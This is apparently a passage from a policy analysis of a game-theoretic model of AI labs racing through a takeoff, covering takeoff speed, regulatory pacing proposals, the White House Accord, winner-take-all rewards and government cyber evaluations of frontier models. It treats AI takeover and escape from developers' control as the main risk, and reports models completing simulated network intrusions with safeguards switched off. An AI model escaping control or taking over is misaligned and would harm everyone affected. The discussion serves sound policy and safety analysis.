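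The missing values therefore don't mean that a fast takeoff ends the race. With κ held at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into research. A faster takeoff makes them more reckless because delay protects them less. It doesn't make the contest more decisive, since a month's lead is worth exactly as much as before.

In these calculations, removing the contest first always closes 91% or 92% of the gap between racing and a common rule. This is weak evidence on whether fast takeoffs are more dangerous, because Gan recalibrates every case so that a research share of 50% gives a 75% risk. If a 9-month takeoff left less time to find and fix problems than a 36-month one, its risk at that share should be higher.

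The shorter takeoffs matter somewhat because the median forecasts in Gan's own source for this stretch of AI progress run from 9 to 18 months, and the 50% calibration fails for some of them.

### A prize that stays the same

The form of the reward doesn't change with takeoff speed either. A one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds by 1.08 in every case, and the prize is always three times B. The usual argument that a fast takeoff makes the prize decisive implies that a month's lead should then count for more and the losers should get less.

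If losers got nothing, B in the racing condition would be 0 and π would be 1 instead of one half. The contest's part would then rise from 7.5% to 15%, the same as if κ had doubled, and the labs would reach the 95% limit in the 18-month takeoff. If κ were instead inversely proportional to the takeoff's length, it would be 0.0375 for a 36-month takeoff. The labs would then stop when V reached 4.5% instead of 8.25%, so they would put less than 33% into research. Either change would make takeoff speed matter more than it does in Gan's results.

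The model also has a finish line. Labs serve customers throughout the takeoff, but the model leaves that revenue out of their payoffs. This is a serious omission when the takeoff lasts 69 months, and it distorts the fastest races too. A lab that puts 95% of its computing power into research and 5% into safety has none left to serve customers, yet its chips keep doubling every six months. Adding revenue would give labs a reason to reserve some computing power for customers, but also a reason to improve their models sooner, so it isn't obvious whether they would go faster or slower.

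### Where the inputs come from

The 18-month race comes from how Gan calibrates the model, so it isn't a prediction. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, calculates how much of the resulting speed can be explained by discounting and by labs ignoring the harm to others, and sets κ to explain the rest. If real labs hurry for a reason outside the model, such as military competition or pressure from investors, that speed is counted as an effect of the contest.

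Changing the assumed speed has a fairly small effect on κ. Raising the assumed research share from 25% to 75% increases κ from 0.061 to 0.082 and the racing risk from 66% to 79%. A small error in κ could therefore make a large difference to the predicted speed.

Four other inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American regulation. The example has three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That chance falls to about 40% under a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

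Gan uses the 40% to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. The calibration treats the regulatory system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues but computing power stops growing. In the original example, by contrast, assessors would respond to evidence about particular systems and could require safer designs as well as delay. If the pause left a risk above about 49%, again no κ would fit the assumed racing speed.

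The 40% figure may be optimistic as a forecast for such a system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements, and the pressure to continue could make their approval a formality. This is an objection to the regulatory system, though, and researchers might still learn as much from a pause as Gan assumes.

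The fixed research share is also a problem because a lab in Gan's model has to slow down from the start or not at all. Most of the danger comes near the end, so a sensible lab might race through the early stages and then slow down. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that rules imposing a constant share add most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, when it is less useful. A rule that slowed labs mainly towards the end might therefore achieve a given reduction in risk with less total delay than Gan's common rule.

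### Publishing every finding

Open research does surprisingly well in Gan's model. If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately and all the labs can use it at once, they share one frontier and arrive together, so research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning. Each lab's work also advances the whole industry, so it affects the shared danger and the arrival date in the same proportion as under a common rule. The labs therefore choose to slow down to the common rule's pace.

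In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness means firms can see each other's progress and respond to it. Gan's version goes further by letting firms use each other's discoveries, so no firm has a lead for the others to respond to.

Real publication would fall short of this. If labs published their findings after three months, a discovery could still give the lab that made it a three-month head start, enough to improve that lab's odds by about 25% at the baseline κ. Labs could also keep their best work private. The danger in Gan's model is mainly that AI escapes its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out the harm that other people might do with published methods.

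Foreign competitors could use the findings too. The AI Futures Project favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but is less keen on the United States doing it alone. For domestic regulation, it recommends publishing safety research, partly to stop companies from disguising capability work as safety work, since they would have to share the results with their rivals. It adds that the case against publishing everything is weaker if Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

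### One lab slows down

If one lab cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% as large as the one that would result if all three labs cut their share to 0.06%.

The rivals slow down because each now has nearly a one-in-two chance of winning the prize. Another month of head start would raise that chance by about 1.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.7 before. But each rival's expected reward is also higher, at about 2.5B instead of 2B, so the extra month would add only about 2.3% to it, and the rival has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were worth less than three times B, the rivals would instead speed up in response to a small amount of restraint.

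Without enforcement, the three labs would not keep a promise to adopt the common rule's pace. At that pace, a lab that arrived a month early would gain 2.75% and add only about 0.08% to the cumulative hazard. The incentive for one lab to break the promise would grow as the industry became safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation and presents voluntary steps that Anthropic has already taken towards those proposals. On Gan's figures, such steps would do much more good as a model for a law than through their direct effect on rivals.

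### The White House Accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

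Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, though it says that turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, so in Gan's model it leaves the racing condition unchanged and the labs don't slow down. It could still reduce the risk by getting the labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% and kept its research share at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 46% by the model's figures. But safer systems make speed less dangerous, so the labs raise their research share to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety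 share, a common rule would reduce it to 4%.

A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement, and Gan may overstate how much of the benefit the labs would give back. Labs that spend 75% on research and 25% on safety have nothing left for customers, so a lab that cared about revenue would probably stop sooner. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, and the model can't show how well audits would work. Making the four layers compulsory would help enforce them but would still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

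### A limit for every lab

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is already a fairly detailed proposal for a common rule on research shares. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move some of that computing power from capability research to customers and safety. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

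Gan's formula gives a shorter delay of about seven months if the labs cut their research share from 50% to 15% at the start of the takeoff. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Larsen and Dean's cap could begin before the takeoff. In Gan's model, the risk is 52% at a research share of 10% and 66% at 25%, so at 15% it would be somewhere in between. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

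The common rule that lowers the risk to 6% delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months. Gan's model has no foreign competitors, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, and that domestic regulation could therefore allow a delay of about a year at most. The relevant result may then be the one that limits the delay to 12 months, which leaves the risk at 47%. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He concludes that it would probably require an international agreement.

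## What rewards AI companies and states face today

In Gan's model, the prize for winning the race is three times the value each losing lab keeps. Nobody can check that figure because nobody has won yet. Company accounts and government statements give some evidence of what the competitors expect to win, but most of it is consistent with both a single decisive prize and continuing rewards.

### Shared earnings and high valuations

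Several AI companies now earn large revenues at the same time. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is winning the race. If so, OpenAI's revenue grew quickly even as a rival overtook it, which is what models with continuing rewards predict. But a race for a single prize could look the same until somebody won it. In Han and colleagues' game, both teams sell products in every round, yet the final prize still determines how they play if the race is short.

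Valuations depend on expected earnings, so they may include a winner-take-all prize. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Karpf writes that before the sale, the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

Suppose this $30 trillion is yearly revenue, a tenth of it is profit, and investors pay 20 times a company's yearly profit. A company that took the whole market would then be worth $60 trillion. A price of $1.75 trillion would be right for a company certain to get about 3% of the market, or for one with a 3% chance of getting all of it. The average reward is the same in both cases, as in Hirshleifer's contest formulas, so the valuation alone is no evidence of whether the reward is continuous or winner-take-all.

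Spending also leaves it unclear whether AI companies expect a final prize. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A company might accept losses like that to stay in contention for a final prize, or because it expects no final prize but thinks its customers would leave as soon as a rival had a better model.

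### How long a lead lasts

A leading AI company that stopped improving its models would soon have little to sell. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

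Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. This resembles the flow payoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But if last year's best model is nearly free, most of the profit may go to whoever has this year's, so a market can be highly decisive in every period even if it has no finish line.

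The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag more directly. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed American ones. On short tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The followers are also cheaper. On tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents.

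A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller lead in capability, because capability may be growing faster. The institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

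| Doubling time | Lag | Leader's task length, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 to 10 months | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 6 to 10 months | 2.4 to 4.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 4 to 7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

The followers have come closer in time under either estimate. They have also come closer in capability if the newer estimate of 4.7 months, which covers the whole period since late 2024, was right throughout, but not if the 8-month estimate was right for 2025. The calculation is rough and covers only one kind of skill. The institute warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American ones in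 cyber capability.

Closed rivals can catch up much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks.

Followers can take some of the leader's customers without matching it. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese models. This is good evidence that present earnings are not winner-take-all, but weaker evidence about a future prize, since a company that picks a cheap model to answer customers' questions might still pay almost anything for one that could do its research.

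### What governments think they are racing for

Government statements often suggest a single prize. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan for AI "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, and argues that neither the United States nor China can dominate the technology. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI will have a permanent strategic advantage, which would make going as fast as possible the only rational choice.

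The government has also acted as though a lead were worth protecting. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An official might want such an order because they believed in a decisive prize, or only because they wanted a few months to repair American systems before others could use the models to attack them. The models were available again by July 1, which fits the second motive better.

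*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how AGI might lead the United States or China to gain or lose power and influence. Influence comes in degrees, and a country can lose it after gaining it, so it is closer to a continuous reward than to a winner-take-all prize. The framework could still include a decisive advantage as an extreme case.

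Amodei (2026) relies on both kinds of reward in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He describes a race to the bottom among companies, driven by commercial incentives, and thinks coordination would let them slow down without losing their commercial advantage. Between states, he describes stakes much closer to winner-take-all. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He repeats in his November sequel that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

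This limit may be tight. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at only about a year, and the lag in the British cyber tests is shorter. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects the plan, arguing that slowing down would help China.

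Bauschard agrees that the United States shouldn't stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An army of drones also needs minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model doesn't supply. To be decisive, a lead would have to let one country do something the other couldn't counter, and outlast the next model release. Bauschard adds that trying to build an overwhelming lead could provoke a war, because China might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent.

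Anthropic says the United States has a substantial lead in computing power but could lose it by making it easier for China to catch up. This describes a continuing contest, at least for now, although the company also warns of an authoritarian triumph if democracies lose the contest.

### Has anybody won a technology before?

The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with electricity and cars. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford all became rich, but being first gave none of their countries lasting power over the others, and every developed country now has both technologies. These examples favour continuous rewards only if AI is no more than a normal transformative technology, a condition the post itself sets. People who expect a decisive prize think AI is different because it can improve itself.

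Nuclear weapons are a harder case, since they gave their first owner an enormous military advantage. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the bomb. It expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, though it allows for an exception if the advantage is immediately decisive. An essay published by Lawfare, a legal and national security site, argues that even a superweapon would not end the race by itself, because its owner would have to use it to conquer a peaceful competitor before that competitor caught up. Whether the race has an end therefore depends partly on what the leading government would be willing to do.

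The American and Chinese governments may also disagree about how much winning the race is worth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to accept models one or two years behind America's and put them to work sooner in robots, drones and missile targeting. The post infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about being behind. This is an American blogger's reading of Chinese policy, and a country short of advanced chips might choose the same strategy whatever it believed. But if the inference is right, a model that gives both states the same prize gap is wrong about at least one of them.

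Official language is unreliable evidence of the rewards states face. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and the public in both countries discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It describes a circle in which governments use talk of a race to justify spending and export controls, and people then cite the spending and controls as proof of a race. Such talk can still change behaviour, because governments that wrongly believed in a decisive prize would race as hard as if it existed.

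### How steady progress can cross a threshold

A decisive prize is more plausible if a small improvement can suddenly make a large difference. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an example. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

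Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login details. The range was smaller than most company networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, computing power or different prompts.

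The change looks much more gradual on other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and on simulated attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
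| Real systems, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

This is partly because a long attack works only if every necessary step works. If an attack has 32 steps, and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finishes 3% of the time. At 0.95 it finishes 19% of the time, and at 0.99 about 73%. Raising the success rate at each step by a tenth therefore takes the model from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

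An earlier range, The Last Ones, does have 32 steps. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 and never reached the end, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and reached the end in 3 of its 10 attempts. Real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, but the pattern is similar. An attacker who wants the data at the end of the chain gets nothing from the first 16 steps, so the reward jumps even though the number of completed steps rises fairly smoothly.

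This undermines one argument for continuing rewards, Christiano's view that a slightly worse AI is almost as useful as a slightly better one, but it doesn't show that the race is winner-take-all. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones soon after Mythos Preview did, so the first model to cross that threshold didn't stop the next from crossing it. A real target can also respond, perhaps by using the same models to find and repair its weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Crossing a threshold would win the race only if it let the leader stop others from crossing it too.

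### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Such a threshold would matter most in AI research, where the leader could use its advantage to extend its lead. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* replies that the letter assumes companies are close to fully automating this research, and asks whether that is true. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that some critics were also unconvinced by the company's warning in June.

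Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its AI progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

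Both statements could be true. If writing code takes up 20% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.2 times as fast, because the other 80% takes as long as before. AI could also be contributing a lot but only keeping progress steady, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Or things may have changed between the two statements. A measured rate of progress is better evidence of acceleration than an executive's description of what is causing the progress, but October's figures wouldn't show an acceleration that began later.

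Even a clear acceleration in AI development would be consistent with both winner-take-all and continuous rewards. Amodei thinks self-improvement is starting across the industry. If every developer speeds up equally, nobody's lead in time grows, although each month of lead is worth more.

### What would distinguish the two

Stock prices could help show which kind of reward AI companies face, now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic. News that puts one company ahead should reduce its rivals' value much more if investors expect a single winner than if they expect a growing market with room for several companies. For this test, the news would have to change who is ahead without changing what people expect of AI in general, as when a research team moves from one company to another. An impressive new model could raise all the companies' share prices under either kind of reward.

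The best evidence of which kind of reward applies would be what happens to a follower that reaches a capability level several months after the leader. The follower can still win customers or restore the military balance if rewards are continuous, but it gains little if the race is winner-take-all, because the leader has already taken the market or can stop the follower from using what it has built.

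A government that waited for that result might learn it had lost only when it was too late to respond. An earlier warning would be a lead in capability that grew with each generation of models while AI did more of the research. It would be more worrying if the leader also stopped selling its best models and used them at full speed for its own research. A company could withhold a dangerous model for safety, but one that gave up the revenue while using the model to speed up its own research would be expecting a larger reward later.
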